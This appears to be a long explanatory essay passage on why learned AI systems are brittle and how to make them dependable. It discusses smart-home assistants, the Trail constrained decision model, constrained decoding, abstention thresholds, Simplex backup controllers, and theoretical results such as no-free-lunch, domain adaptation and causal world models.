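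For a household that gives 20 commands a day, the three success rates mean the following:

| Success rate | Failures |
|---|---|
| 99% | 73 a year |
| 99.9% | 7 a year |
| 99.999% | one every 14 years |

A model that reached 99.9% through general progress would probably need no further work on reliability to control lights, because seven wrong lamps a year would bother almost nobody. Seven unlocked front doors a year would be much more serious. For locks, an owner needs either far fewer failures or a system that flags its failures, and higher accuracy has so far done little to help agents detect which of their answers are wrong.

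The optimists' best evidence is the growth in time horizons, which strongly suggests that models will keep failing less often on a given task. But people check a model's work less as it improves, so if the remaining failures are no easier to predict, each one is more likely to go unnoticed.

### A general model with one job

A large language model used only to switch lights is still a general model, because its developer built it for many tasks, and this affects how it fails. A program built only for lights can pick the wrong lamp but can't turn up the heating. When the German reviewer asked Alexa+ to change a lamp's brightness, it turned up the heating.

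A narrow job also doesn't limit how people phrase their requests. The owner may want to control only the lights but can ask in any words, and the agents in the Princeton study lost the most accuracy to rewording. That same freedom of wording is what allows an indirect request like "it's too bright in here" to work.

Further training on household commands can make a general model more specialized. This worked well for the small model in HomeBench, the test with 100 simulated homes. Results with CLIP suggest that a model adapted to one set of conditions may lose some of its robustness to others, though a household might not notice this if it never buys a new kind of lamp.

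## Does constraining a learned system make it more dependable, and what does it cost?

A builder can stop a general model from controlling the heating, without improving the model, by making it choose from a list of permitted commands. The most direct test of this idea so far is Trail, a household assistant from November 2026.

### Choosing instead of writing

Masood, Vasisht and Gupta (2026), in *Trail*, used a decision model, which is a language model adapted to score a list of options instead of producing text. The options come from the home's register, which lists every device, the operations it supports and the values it accepts. When someone says "dim the living room light to 40%", Trail takes five steps:

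1. It asks the model which room the request refers to, offering every room in the register plus "none".
2. It takes the most probable room and asks which device in that room, again with "none" as an option.
3. It takes the most probable device and asks which of its operations the speaker wants.
4. It multiplies the three probabilities and refuses the request if the product is below 0.27.
5. Otherwise, ordinary code usually works out the value. It copies 40 from this request, and for "2 degrees cooler" it would subtract 2 from the current temperature. It refuses a value that the device can't accept.

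Suppose the model gives the living room 0.95, the light 0.90 and the brightness setting 0.95. Trail accepts the request:

0.95 × 0.90 × 0.95 = 0.81

With a vaguer request, the probabilities might be lower at every step, and Trail would refuse:

0.60 × 0.55 × 0.70 = 0.23

Trail can't send a command to an air purifier the home doesn't have, but it can still pick the wrong lamp. If two lamps in the room fit the request equally well and get 0.48 each, the product is 0.95 × 0.48 × 0.95 = 0.43, so Trail switches one of them. Even a three-way tie, at 0.32 each, would pass with 0.29. Trail also continues with the highest-scoring real device when "none" scores higher. If "none" gets 0.60 and a lamp gets 0.35, the product can still reach 0.32. Masood and colleagues chose this design so that one uncertain step would not decide the whole request.

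Whether 0.27 is a sensible threshold depends on the cost of a mistake, as with the smoke alarm. Suppose a wrong action is k times as bad as a needless refusal, and c is the chance that the action is right. Acting is then better when (1 − c) × k is less than c, which means

c > k ÷ (k + 1)

Trail uses a threshold of 0.27 for every device. If the product it computes were the true chance of being right, that threshold would make sense only where a wrong action is about a third as bad as a needless refusal. That may be reasonable for a lamp, but wrongly unlocking a front door might be 99 times as bad as needlessly refusing to unlock it, in which case the threshold should be 0.99.

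Masood and colleagues illustrate the problem with a small home where the living room light is off and the balcony light is on. When asked to "turn off the light", three small language models that write their own commands chose the living room light, and Trail refused. The researchers count the refusal as correct because the request is ambiguous, but a person would probably have known to turn off the balcony light. When asked to make a room at 21°C "a bit warmer", Trail set the thermostat to 26°C, a valid command that few people would have wanted.

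### Trail against a model that writes freely

The main comparison was between Trail and Qwen3.5-4B, the language model on which Trail's decision model is based. The researchers trained Qwen3.5-4B further on about 22,000 household requests and let it write commands freely. They tested both systems on 14,166 requests from familiar homes, adapted from HomeBench, and on about 2,000 requests in which they had changed the home, its description or the wording. On familiar homes, the retrained Qwen model scored 89.7% and Trail scored 86.2%. On the changed requests, the Qwen model's score fell to 69.8%, while Trail scored 85.3%.

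| What changed | Free writer | Trail |
|---|---|---|
| Information about a device is missing | 24.5% | 88.5% |
| The answer depends on a device's current state | 47.0% | 99.5% |
| Commands have new names | 60.0% | 91.5% |
| One fact about the home differs | 79.9% | 85.1% |
| A device has unfamiliar abilities | 62.0% | 67.0% |
| The whole home is new | 67.0% | 68.5% |
| Rooms or devices have new names | 91.5% | 92.0% |
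| The register is in a different format | 91.0% | 85.5% |
| The home is much larger | 95.0% | 90.5% |

The first three rows account for about 95% of Trail's overall advantage. On the other six kinds of change combined, Trail scored about 82% and the free writer about 81%.

Trail's advantage in those three rows has several causes. When information is missing, the correct response is to refuse, which favours a system with a refusal threshold. When the answer depends on a device's state, ordinary code does the arithmetic for Trail, while the free writer has to do it itself. When commands have new names, Trail selects them from the register, while the free writer tends to produce the names it learned in training. Masood and colleagues did not test Trail with any of these parts removed, or the free writer with its output limited to valid commands, so the separate effect of the list of options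 is unknown.

Both systems got about a third of the requests in new homes wrong. New room layouts don't seem to be the cause. When the researchers retrained Trail on 80 homes and tested it on 20 others, it scored 86.0%, about the same as before. The wholly new homes also contained unfamiliar types of device, such as sprinklers and pet feeders, which may explain the lower score.

In familiar homes, Trail fell furthest behind the free writer on indirect requests. When people stated only a goal, such as "It is too bright in the kitchen", Trail scored 70.3% and the free writer 77.1%. Amazon and Google replaced their older assistants to handle such requests. Trail was faster, though, typically responding in 0.17 seconds, compared with 0.53 for the free writer.

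All the test requests are synthetic, and the team that built Trail also built the tests. The team used GPT-5 to reword HomeBench's commands and to write six of the nine kinds of change, including the correct answers, and used scripts to produce the other three. One of the scripted kinds tests changes by a stated amount, which Trail has arithmetic code to handle. Designers can easily favour their own system this way without meaning to, so the 15-point advantage needs to be confirmed on requests from people in real homes.

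### Can the refusals be trusted?

Trail's threshold is only as good as the probabilities Trail multiplies. *TypedBench* (Sharma, Duncan and colleagues, 2026) tested six decision models, though not the one in Trail. One task was to rank customer complaints by priority, using a rule stated in the question. When the researchers removed a fact so that two priority levels fitted equally well, a commercial model called Jev still gave its top choice an average probability of 0.89. If Jev chose between two equally suitable lamps in the same way, no reasonable threshold would detect the tie. Three open models built on the same family of language models as Trail's model did better, dividing the probability between the two levels.

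Jev's accuracy on this task also varied by 24 percentage points depending on how the researchers worded the same rule. When they left out the right option, Jev chose "none of the above" only about half the time.

Poor calibration can make a carefully chosen threshold harmful. In another task, a missed phishing email counted as 20 times as bad as a false alarm, so an email was worth flagging if its chance of being phishing exceeded 1 in 21, or 4.8%. But Jev was underconfident and gave even most legitimate emails a phishing probability above 4.8%. The rule therefore flagged 498 of 500 emails, although Jev's top answer was usually right.

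### Forcing a valid format

Developers can still restrict the output of a model that writes its own commands. Language models write one token, usually a word or part of a word, at a time. Constrained decoding sets the probability of every token that would break a required format to zero and scales up the rest. Suppose someone wants the floor lamp, and the model gives 50% to the floor lamp, 30% to the desk lamp and 20% to a ceiling lamp that the home doesn't have. Ruling out the ceiling lamp raises the probability of the floor lamp to 62.5% and that of the desk lamp to 37.5%.

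The constraint makes the system more likely to switch on the right lamp, but also more likely to switch on the wrong one. Without it, a command for the ceiling lamp would have produced an error message, so the owner would have known that something went wrong. With it, some of those failures become commands that run and switch on the desk lamp, with no error message.

Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, prove that the first effect is general. Let Z be the share of probability that the constraint leaves in place at each step on the way to the right answer. Then

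chance of the right answer = unconstrained chance ÷ (Z₁ × Z₂ × … )

Z is never greater than 1, so the chance can't fall. The proof assumes that the prompt and any earlier reasoning stay the same and that the constraint allows the right answer. If the owner bought a lamp yesterday and the register doesn't list it yet, a constraint based on the register rules out the right answer.

In tests of eleven open models, constrained output was at least as accurate as free output when the prompt and format were the same. For example, when six models had to join the last letters of several names, constraining the final answer raised accuracy by three to six percentage points.

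Ray (2026), in *The Constraint Tax*, got the opposite result with three very small models. A strict format raised the share of valid outputs from 61.5% to 100%, but the share of correct answers fell from 19.7% to 11.0%. Many of the lost correct answers had been in a form that software couldn't use, so the share of answers that were both correct and usable fell less, from 12.0% to 11.0%.

Ray's calendar test, in which a small model had to turn requests into calendar entries, is more troubling. Enforcing the format lowered accuracy from 91.5% to 48.0%, although every entry was valid with or without enforcement. Nearly all the errors were only in the length of the meeting, such as a 30-minute meeting booked for 180 minutes.

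That result is hard to reconcile with the proof, because a constraint that removes only invalid output has almost nothing to remove when the output is already valid. Most likely, the two set-ups differed in something else, such as the prompt or the order in which the model had to fill in the fields. Nguyen and colleagues attribute most of the losses reported in earlier studies to differences of this kind. A developer who turns on a strict format in ordinary software may still introduce such a difference without noticing. Ray recommends letting the model work out its answer freely and then putting the answer into the required format.

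Constraints help most when a model can produce the right answer but not the required format. In *Constrained Decoding for Diffusion Language Models via Efficient Inference over Finite Automata* (2026), the model Dream chose and wrote function calls correctly 63.9% of the time in one format and 22.4% in another. Enforcing a strict format would also have prevented some of GPT-4o's failures on HomeBench, but not those in which the model overlooked information about the home. Constrained decoding can be slow. *When Correct Isn't Usable* (2026), which promotes a rival method, reports that constrained models took 3.6 to 8.2 times as long on a set of arithmetic problems.

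### The price of declining to answer

Refusing a doubtful request is an example of abstention, and researchers judge it by two figures:

coverage = questions answered ÷ all questions

error rate = wrong answers ÷ questions answered

According to *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (2026), Chow showed in 1970 that the best rule is to abstain when confidence falls below a threshold based on the penalty for abstaining. Raising the threshold usually lowers the error rate and never increases coverage, the share of cases the system answers.

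Gogulapati (2026), in *ShiftGuard*, measured this trade on 10,000 small photographs, of which an image classifier got 7.1% wrong. With a threshold on its uncertainty, the classifier answered 84.8% of them, and only 2.05% of those answers were wrong. The published rates imply the following numbers:

| | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Answered | 8,308 | 174 |
| Declined | 984 | 534 |

The threshold stopped three-quarters of the errors, but withheld nearly two correct answers for each error it stopped. That is probably worthwhile if a person can look at the declined photographs. Gogulapati had set the threshold using 1,000 other labelled photographs, which gave at least 95% confidence that the true error rate was below 5%. This guarantee applies only to photographs from the same source.

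Language models can learn to abstain too, but the skill doesn't transfer well. In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) told a model to answer trivia questions only when it was confident enough. It answered 79.4% of them and got 42.9% of those answers wrong. They then trained a second component to judge each proposed answer. With this addition, the system answered 30.9% of the questions and got 14.5% of those answers wrong. It gave about 30 fewer wrong answers and 19 fewer right ones per 100 questions.

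On a second set of questions, the selector answered only 9.5%, and 43% of those answers were wrong. The researchers' scoring penalised mistakes, and the selector scored below zero, the score for declining every question. The grading was strict and rejected some answers that were worded differently from the official ones. Correcting the grading in the cases that a person had reviewed brought the score close to zero, but did not show that the selector was useful on these questions.

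Telling a model to abstain can make it withhold correct answers. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) counted 378 cases in which a changed prompt led small models to withhold an answer they had previously given. The withheld answer had been correct in 45.8% of these cases.

Abstention catches only errors that come with low confidence, so it would not have helped the couple who put a cot in their kitchen.

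### A simple controller in reserve

Engineers who can't verify a complicated controller sometimes pair it with a simple one they can verify. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes this design, called Simplex, for systems based on deep learning. A high-performance controller normally runs the machine, a safe controller stands by, and a monitor selects which one is in control.

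In *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017), the monitor checks whether running the complicated controller for one more interval and then handing over to the safe one could lead to a forbidden state. If it could, the monitor switches to the safe controller immediately.

Take a learned heating controller in a house where the temperature must never fall below 5°C, because the pipes might freeze. Suppose the monitor checks once an hour, the house can lose at most 1°C an hour, and it loses another half a degree before the backup heating takes effect. The learned controller may stay in charge as long as the temperature is at least

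5 + 1 + 0.5 = 6.5°C

Above 6.5°C, the pipes won't freeze whatever the learned controller does, so nobody has to understand how it works. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes this as separating a controller's capability from its authority to act.

The guarantee depends on the monitor's assumptions. If somebody leaves a window open and the house loses 3°C an hour, a monitor that allows for a loss of 1°C an hour will switch too late. The monitor and the safe controller must also work correctly, because Simplex protects only against faults in the complicated controller.

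A cautious monitor reduces performance. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction* (Jäger, Friedrich and Seyffer, 2026) applied the design to a mobile robot, which stayed safe under deliberately introduced faults and under a learned controller. The learned controller could act freely only in situations from which the backup had a proven way to recover. If engineers can prove recovery from only a few situations, the backup takes over often and the robot benefits less from learning. Switching controllers can also do harm. *Dynamic-Weighted Simplex Strategy for Learning Enabled Cyber Physical Systems* (2019) gives the example of pacemakers, which are sensitive to tiny changes in control.

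A backup also needs a safe action to take. Heating the house is safe, but stopping a driverless taxi may not be. Waymo's stopped cars blocked roads in San Francisco during the power cut. The monitor also doesn't catch mistakes that nobody has defined as dangerous, so a house at 12°C would make its occupants miserable without triggering the backup.

By default, Home Assistant reverses the order, handling what it can with fixed commands and sending only the remaining requests to a language model. "Turn on the kitchen light" therefore works the same way every time, while "It's dark in the kitchen, can you help?" goes to the model. This protects the simple commands whose failures most annoyed owners of Alexa+ and Gemini, but it doesn't check the model's answers to other requests.

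### Rules inside the model

A builder can also limit what a system can learn. A monotonic rule requires the output to move in only one direction as an input rises. If a kitchen controller adds up weighted readings to estimate how likely someone is to want light, its builder can forbid a negative weight on darkness. A darker room will then never make the controller less likely to switch on the light, whatever patterns the training data contain.

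Without such a rule, learned systems sometimes get the order wrong. Sharma and colleagues gave decision models series of complaints of increasing severity. Jev never rated a worse complaint lower than a milder one, but the weakest models kept the right order in only about half of the series. Built-in rules may also make models more consistent with one another. Singh and Castillo suspected that their rule about rehabilitation had this effect.

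A monotonic rule constrains the direction of an effect but not its size. When low sun shone onto the kitchen sensor, such a rule would have required the controller to be at least as certain that nobody wanted light as it was in ordinary daylight. The rule can also be wrong, since a family watching a film wants the room dark.

Physical laws are safer to build in because they don't vary between families. A heating program could reject any forecast in which an empty house warms up on a freezing night with the furnace off. But a physically possible forecast can still be wrong. Built-in physical knowledge also isn't always needed, since learned weather models often beat physics-based ones without it.

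### The bitter lesson

The success of those weather models fits a well-known argument against building in human knowledge. Richard Sutton (2019), in *The Bitter Lesson*, looks back over 70 years of AI research and finds the same sequence again and again:

1. Researchers build their own knowledge into a system.
2. This helps at first, and they find it satisfying.
3. Progress then levels off, and the built-in knowledge may even get in the way.
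4. The breakthrough comes from an opposing approach that relies on search or learning with far more computation.

In chess, a program relying on massive search beat the world champion in 1997, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to capture how people understand the game. The same happened in Go twenty years later. In speech recognition, statistical methods outperformed programs built on knowledge of words and the human vocal tract, and in vision, learned networks replaced hand-designed features. Sutton expects this pattern to continue because computation keeps getting cheaper. If he is right, Trail's tree of rooms and devices is a temporary aid for small models, and larger ones will soon do better without it.

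The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied to Sutton a week later, in *A Better Lesson*, that people had only moved their knowledge elsewhere. Engineers designed convolutional networks to recognise an object anywhere in a picture, because learning this from examples would take vastly more computation. They also choose and label the training data and design the network. The correction is fair, but Sutton had already acknowledged that modern vision systems keep convolution and a few similar built-in properties, so the two disagree mostly about how much to build in.

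Sutton's history is about which methods perform best, and the best performer isn't always dependable. KataGo learned Go by the methods he recommends, yet it failed to protect its large rings of stones. Researchers used a hand-written rule to stop its first attackers.

Sutton's view of learning is compatible with engineers' use of constraints, because limiting what a system may do is different from limiting what it can learn. The rules of Go forbid illegal moves, and nobody thinks this holds KataGo back. Lean's kernel rejects every invalid step in a proof, but it left Claude free to look for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in any way it could. Neither constraint specifies how to play well or how to find a proof, so neither would hold back a better learner.

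Trail has constraints of both kinds. Its register lists the devices in the house, which a model couldn't work out from other people's homes, however much computation it used. A better model could use the same register. But the tree of rooms, devices and operations also builds in assumptions about how people make requests. It produces one command for each part of a request, so "turn off all the lights" doesn't fit unless an earlier step splits it up. Trail's lower score on indirect requests may be an early sign of the drawback Sutton describes, though the experiment can't separate the tree's effect from that of the rest of the design.

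Larger models will probably be able to subtract two degrees and copy an unfamiliar command name, so much of Trail's measured advantage may not last. But greater size won't give them information about whether an owner wants voice commands to be able to unlock the front door. An owner who doesn't want this can leave the unlock operation out of the register, and Trail can then never select it, however highly the model scores it.

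## Is brittleness a general limit of learning from data?

An owner who leaves the unlock operation out of Trail's register supplies a fact that no other household's data contains. Some critics think that learning from data always leaves gaps like this, and that brittleness is therefore here to stay. They tend to run together two claims:

- The strong claim is that no learned system can be dependable outside its training distribution.
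- The weak claim is that nobody can guarantee that a learned system will be dependable there without further assumptions.

Learning from data does not always produce a brittle system. A kitchen controller that relies on the motion sensor keeps its accuracy when the family starts leaving the radio on all day. The weather model trained without one ocean's strong storms still forecast those storms far better than a model trained on no strong storms at all. A program keeps working in new conditions if it has learned a relationship that still holds there. It is harder to know beforehand whether a program has learned such a relationship, and three mathematical results bear on that question.

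### No free lunch

The physicist David Wolpert proved the first "no free lunch" theorems for machine learning in the 1990s. The kitchen controller is small enough to show how they work. The household that goes to bed at eleven produces no data on motion after midnight, in either a dark room or a bright one. Its wishes in those two situations could follow any of four patterns:

| Wanted after midnight (dark room, bright room) | Program that answers "on, off" | Program that answers "off, off" |
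|---|---|---|
| on, on | 1 right | 0 right |
| on, off | 2 right | 1 right |
| off, on | 0 right | 1 right |
| off, off | 1 right | 2 right |
| Average | 1 right | 1 right |

Any other program also averages one right out of two, no better than tossing a coin. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) proves the general version by counting. If there are n inputs, m of them in the data, and k possible answers to each, then kⁿ⁻ᵐ patterns fit the data. Any given answer to an unseen input is correct in exactly 1/k of those patterns.

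The result applies to held-out tests too. Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, imagines one scientist who always picks the method with the best held-out score and another who always picks the worst. Averaged over all possible patterns, they do equally well on unseen inputs. Preferring the best score, as scientists do, must therefore rest on an assumption about the world, and Wolpert says nobody has managed to write it down.

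The theorem weights all possible patterns equally. Wolpert uses the equal weights only as a mathematical tool and doesn't believe that all patterns are equally likely in the real world. He adds that no one can choose a method just by pointing out that some patterns are more likely than others.

The no free lunch theorem does not explain brittleness, because it covers every input missing from the training data, including new ones from the same source. If all patterns were equally likely, image classifiers would fail on ordinary new photographs as badly as on pixelated ones. They do better on the ordinary ones, and an explanation of brittleness has to account for that difference. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) likewise distinguishes the existence of unlearnable problems from failures on unusual test data.

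### Does simplicity rescue learning?

Goldblum and colleagues argue that real data are much simpler than the theorem's average case. They measure complexity by the length of the shortest program that can produce the data. Almost no random data have a short program, and the chance that a random string can be shortened by 20 bits or more is at most 1 in 524,288. Real datasets compress well, and neural networks seem to be biased toward simple patterns. When the researchers rearranged tables of airline delays and advertising clicks into pictures, networks designed for photographs still learned to predict the answers.

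The kitchen-light rule "on if there is motion and the room is dark" is shorter than any rule with an exception for the small hours, so a learner that prefers short rules would switch the light on at three in the morning. That is right if a parent is up with a sick child but wrong if only the cat is moving. Simplicity doesn't favour motion over the radio either, because "follow the radio" is just as short. Goldblum and colleagues' argument explains why one kind of network can learn so many different tasks, but it gives much less reason to expect that network to keep working when conditions change.

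Ebtekar and colleagues argue that using past success to justify a preference for simplicity runs into the same counting argument, because learning which preferences work is itself a learning problem. They add that what counts as simple depends on the language the programs are written in. They propose an ideal predictor that favours programs that are short given all the information it already has. Another method can outperform it only to the extent that the method's code already contains extra information about the data. No computer can run this ideal predictor, though Ebtekar and colleagues see some evidence that leading AI systems roughly approximate it. Their theorem also only compares predictors, so even the best one available may be wrong.

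The weak claim is compatible with very low error rates. *Hallucination is Inevitable for LLMs with the Open World Assumption* (2025) uses the no-free-lunch theorem to argue that nobody can rank learned systems without assuming something about the test data. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) also uses the theorem. As its title indicates, errors that must happen somewhere may still be too rare to matter.

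### A new house without labels

A builder moving a system to a new house usually has some unlabelled readings from it. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, asked when such readings, together with labelled data from the old house, are enough. They considered three assumptions:

1. The right answer for any given reading is the same in both houses (covariate shift).
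2. The readings in the two houses look alike, in the sense of a small divergence.
3. Some single program does well in both houses.

They proved that the first assumption is not enough when combined with only one of the others, whatever algorithm the builder uses.

A variation on one of their examples shows why. Suppose a brightness sensor reports whole numbers from 0 to 999, and a program can only choose a threshold below which it turns the light on. In the old house, the sensor reports only odd numbers and nobody ever wants light, while in the new house, the sensor reports only even numbers and people always want light. Each number has only one right answer, so covariate shift holds. The readings also look alike, because any range of numbers contains nearly the same share of each house's readings, within 0.2 percentage points. But a program that learned "always off" in the old house is wrong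 every time in the new one.

Unlabelled readings can't help, because a third house could produce exactly the same even numbers and never want light. Any program that suits one of these two houses will fail in the other. The Ben-David bound, which was so loose for the X-ray networks, is exact here:

0% source error + 0.2% for the divergence + 99.8% best joint error = 100%

The other pair of assumptions fails for a more familiar reason. The builder may know that some program suits both houses without knowing which one, because predictions based on motion and on the clock can match throughout the old house's data but differ in the new house.

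No real sensor behaves like the one with odd and even numbers, and the theorem shows that such cases exist, not that they are common. Ben-David and colleagues say that adaptation clearly works in practice, for animals and people as well as machines. But they also note that in ordinary data, two photographs are almost never identical, so assuming that "the same photograph has the same answer everywhere" rules out hardly anything.

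Popular remedies have the same weakness. One is to give more weight to old examples that resemble the new readings. Ben-David and colleagues describe pairs of tasks that look identical to the builder, where this reweighting greatly helps with one task and does serious harm with the other. Another is to train a network to remove signs of which house its data came from. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that making inputs look alike can't create labels that the old data never contained. According to *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, guarantees under covariate shift require either strong prior knowledge or impractically large samples.

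The impossibility disappears once the builder has labels from the new house, and it may not take many. By a rough formula in *A survey on domain adaptation theory*, the old data stop being useful when the number of new labels reaches

complexity of the programs ÷ (total difference between the houses)²

Threshold programs have a complexity of 1, so with a total difference of 0.1, about 100 labelled readings would be enough. Neural networks have far higher complexity and would need many more.

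### What a robust system must know

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, concluded that a system that does well under a wide range of shifts must have learned an approximate causal model, meaning a diagram of what affects what, together with the probabilities. In the kitchen, cooking leads people both to turn on the radio and to want light. A table of correlations links the radio to the light, but a causal model also implies that forcing the radio on won't make anyone want light.

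Their proof recovers the causal model from the system's decisions alone. Suppose a tester tells the controller that tonight the room will be dark with probability q, and that otherwise nobody will want light. The controller gets no readings and must choose "on" or "off". If p is the chance that someone wants light in a dark room, "on" is right with probability q × p, so the best choice changes when

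q × p = ½

A controller that changes its choice at q = 0.625 acts as if p were 0.8. The tester can repeat the question with the radio forced on and forced off. If the switching point stays the same, the controller is treating the radio as having no effect on whether someone wants light. With enough questions of this kind, the tester can recover the whole model, or an approximate one if the controller makes small errors.

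The theorem's assumptions are demanding. The system must do well under every combination of such changes to every relevant variable, and its decisions must not affect the things that determine the outcome. The second assumption fits a weather forecast better than a thermostat, which changes the temperature it measures. "Learned a causal model" means only that the causal information can be recovered from the system's behaviour. The system need not store a diagram or reason about causes.

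Richens and Everitt also prove the converse of the theorem, that a good enough causal model is sufficient for good decisions under these shifts. The proof doesn't rule out a neural network learning such a model, though the theorem is sometimes taken as bad news for machine learning. Learning one from data is difficult because observations alone usually don't reveal what causes what. For example, months of kitchen records can't show what forcing the radio on would do if people only ever turned it on because they were cooking.

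Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, extended the idea to agents that pursue goals with several steps. Such an agent must have learned how its actions change the world, with an error in each probability P of at most

√(2P(1 − P) ÷ ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

Here n is the number of steps in the longest goals the agent can handle, and δ is how far its success rate may fall short of the best possible. For n = 50 and δ = 0.1, the agent's estimate of a 50% probability can be off by at most 11 percentage points. For an event with a probability of 1 in 1,000, the error can be nearly seven times the probability itself. An agent can therefore be very capable and still behave as if rare events never happen. The theorem also assumes that the world's probabilities stay fixed, so it doesn't cover most of the shifts that make systems fail.

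In *What Capable Agents Must Know*, Nayebi (2026) proves similar results for agents that do well only on average and can't observe everything. He stresses that doing well on a set of tasks forces an agent to learn only the distinctions those tasks test. For example, a controller that does well on every evening task may have learned nothing about three in the morning.

Experiments suggest that causal models help in some conditions and hardly matter in others. As a hidden influence on the data grew stronger in a simulation in *When Do Causal World Models Help Modular LLM Agents* (2026), the squared error of an ordinary sequence model rose from 0.04 to 16.3, while that of a model with the true causal structure stayed near 0.04. The causal model's advantage shrank when the visible data gave good clues to the hidden influence. *Learning Implicit Causal World Models from Multi-Agent Demonstrations*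 (2026) found that a causal diagram did not directly help when the model could observe everything, but did help when the model saw only part of the scene or the layout changed. Learning the diagram from raw sensor readings with few chances to experiment was practically impossible.

### What would change researchers' minds

The theorems do not settle how well real systems will generalise, so researchers base their arguments on tests. The psychologist Gary Marcus has long argued that neural networks generalise poorly beyond examples like those they trained on. François Chollet, the AI researcher who co-founded the ARC Prize Foundation, promotes tests made of unfamiliar puzzles, where stored patterns should help little.

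Chollet has changed his assessment after a test result. On the first of these tests, ARC-AGI-1, language models' scores rose from 0% in 2020 to 5% in 2024. Then OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7%, and 87.5% with 172 times the computation. Willison (2024) quotes Chollet calling this "novel task adaptation ability never seen before in the GPT-family models".

The third version, ARC-AGI-3, consists of games without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal. At its launch in March, ARC Prize (2026) reported scores of 100% for people and 0.26% for leading AI models. The AI score doesn't show how well the models of late 2026 perform, and the foundation has since tested OpenAI's much newer GPT-6 Astra. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports the more useful finding that models sometimes beat a level without learning the game, so the success didn't help them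 afterwards.

A sceptic who replaces each solved test with a harder one can never lose the general argument, but each specific claim that models will fail a test can be proven wrong. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) credits much of the progress in 2025 to "refinement loops", in which a system repeatedly revises its solution to a single puzzle using feedback. Some competitive networks had only 7 million parameters and no prior training. This supports Chollet's doubts about relying on stored patterns, but undermines any claim that learned systems can't handle novelty.

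Optimists point to how widely a single model can now generalise. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) cites a language model that forecast time series about as well as purpose-built models, though it was trained only to continue text. *The Illusion of Replacement* (2026) objects that a general model's fit to any particular task is a matter of luck, so someone has to check the fit each time. The optimists' view would be weaker if broader training stopped helping in conditions it didn't include. CLIP showed no advantage on blurred and noisy photographs, which is slight evidence of this, though CLIP is an old model.

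Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect capabilities to keep improving quickly but see a "growing chasm" between tasks whose results are easy to verify and open-ended ones. They had AI agents write research papers, and expert reviewers rejected every paper. They plan to repeat the test with newer models, and good reviews would be evidence against their view. Reviewers also reject many papers written by people, so a comparison with human researchers is important.

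Whether a system's work can be checked probably explains more about its brittleness than whether the task is familiar. Nobody had proved the Riemann hypothesis, so Claude had no example to copy, but the proof checker Lean could verify every step. An unfamiliar research question without such a check is much harder, because the system can't identify which of its attempts have failed.

### People and hand-written programs

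People also do worse in unfamiliar conditions, and their performance doesn't always drop less than a learned system's. Whether a system fails more or less often than a person depends on the task. Human listeners made almost as many mistakes as Deep Speech 2 on Indian accents, but far fewer in noise. Waymo's taxis have fewer serious crashes than human drivers.

Hand-written software can fail just as suddenly. In 1996 the first Ariane 5 rocket destroyed itself less than a minute after launch. Its guidance software came from Ariane 4, which had a different flight path, and one number grew too large for the space the program had reserved for it. Investigators traced the failure to a single conversion in the code. A programmer could then say exactly which flights would trigger it, but researchers can rarely do this for a neural network.

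Learned systems differ from people most clearly in the kinds of mistakes they make. A Go champion doesn't lose a huge ring of stones to a beginner, and someone who can add 50-digit numbers can add 3913 and 92. People mostly make mistakes on things other people find difficult, so colleagues know when to double-check. Learned systems' mistakes follow this pattern less closely, which is largely why users fail to anticipate them.

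People can also get the missing information. According to *Causality in the human niche* (2025), people plan with an approximate internal model of the world, which they improve by intervening and watching what happens. A babysitter who finds a cot in the kitchen can ask the parents about the light, or try a dim lamp and see whether the baby stirs. The kitchen controller has no input that can detect a baby. With a language-model assistant, the parents can at least say that the baby now sleeps there, which is the kind of fact the impossibility theorems show to be necessary.

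Copies of a program also make the same mistake at the same time. If 1,000 drivers each have an independent 1% chance of misjudging a dark traffic light, about ten will get it wrong, and the number will almost never exceed 25. If 1,000 cars run identical software that fails in 1% of such situations, the average number of failures is the same, but all 1,000 cars may fail at once. The same is true of hand-written software.

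Users may get better at anticipating these errors with practice, as Go players did once they had heard about the rings. But developers often replace a language model within months, so users have much less time to learn its errors than they have had to learn how other people go wrong.
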